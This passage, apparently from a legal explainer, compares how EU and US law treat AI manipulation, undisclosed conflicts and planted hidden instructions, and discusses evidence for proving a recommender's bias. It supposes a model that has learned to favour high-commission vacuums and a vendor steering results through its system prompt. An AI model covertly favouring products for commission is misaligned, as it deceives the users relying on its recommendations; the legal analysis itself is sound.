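| EU AI Act: manipulation | No | An effect on behaviour can be enough, but the technique must be subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| US investment adviser: an undisclosed conflict | No, since the adviser's own product can create one | No, negligence can be enough |
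| US computer crime: planting a hidden instruction | No | Yes |

Several of the claims against a vendor that sells recommendations require proof of payment, and bank records may provide it faster than any experiment. When a vendor favours its own product, such as a vacuum cleaner, the system prompt and ranking weights are the most important evidence.

If a model has learned to favour high-commission vacuums, a deception claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended this. The authority would, however, have to show that the commission explains the preference, rather than the brand's popularity. Intent or knowledge can still affect how much a company pays, as with civil penalties under the FTC's reviews rule and refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act.
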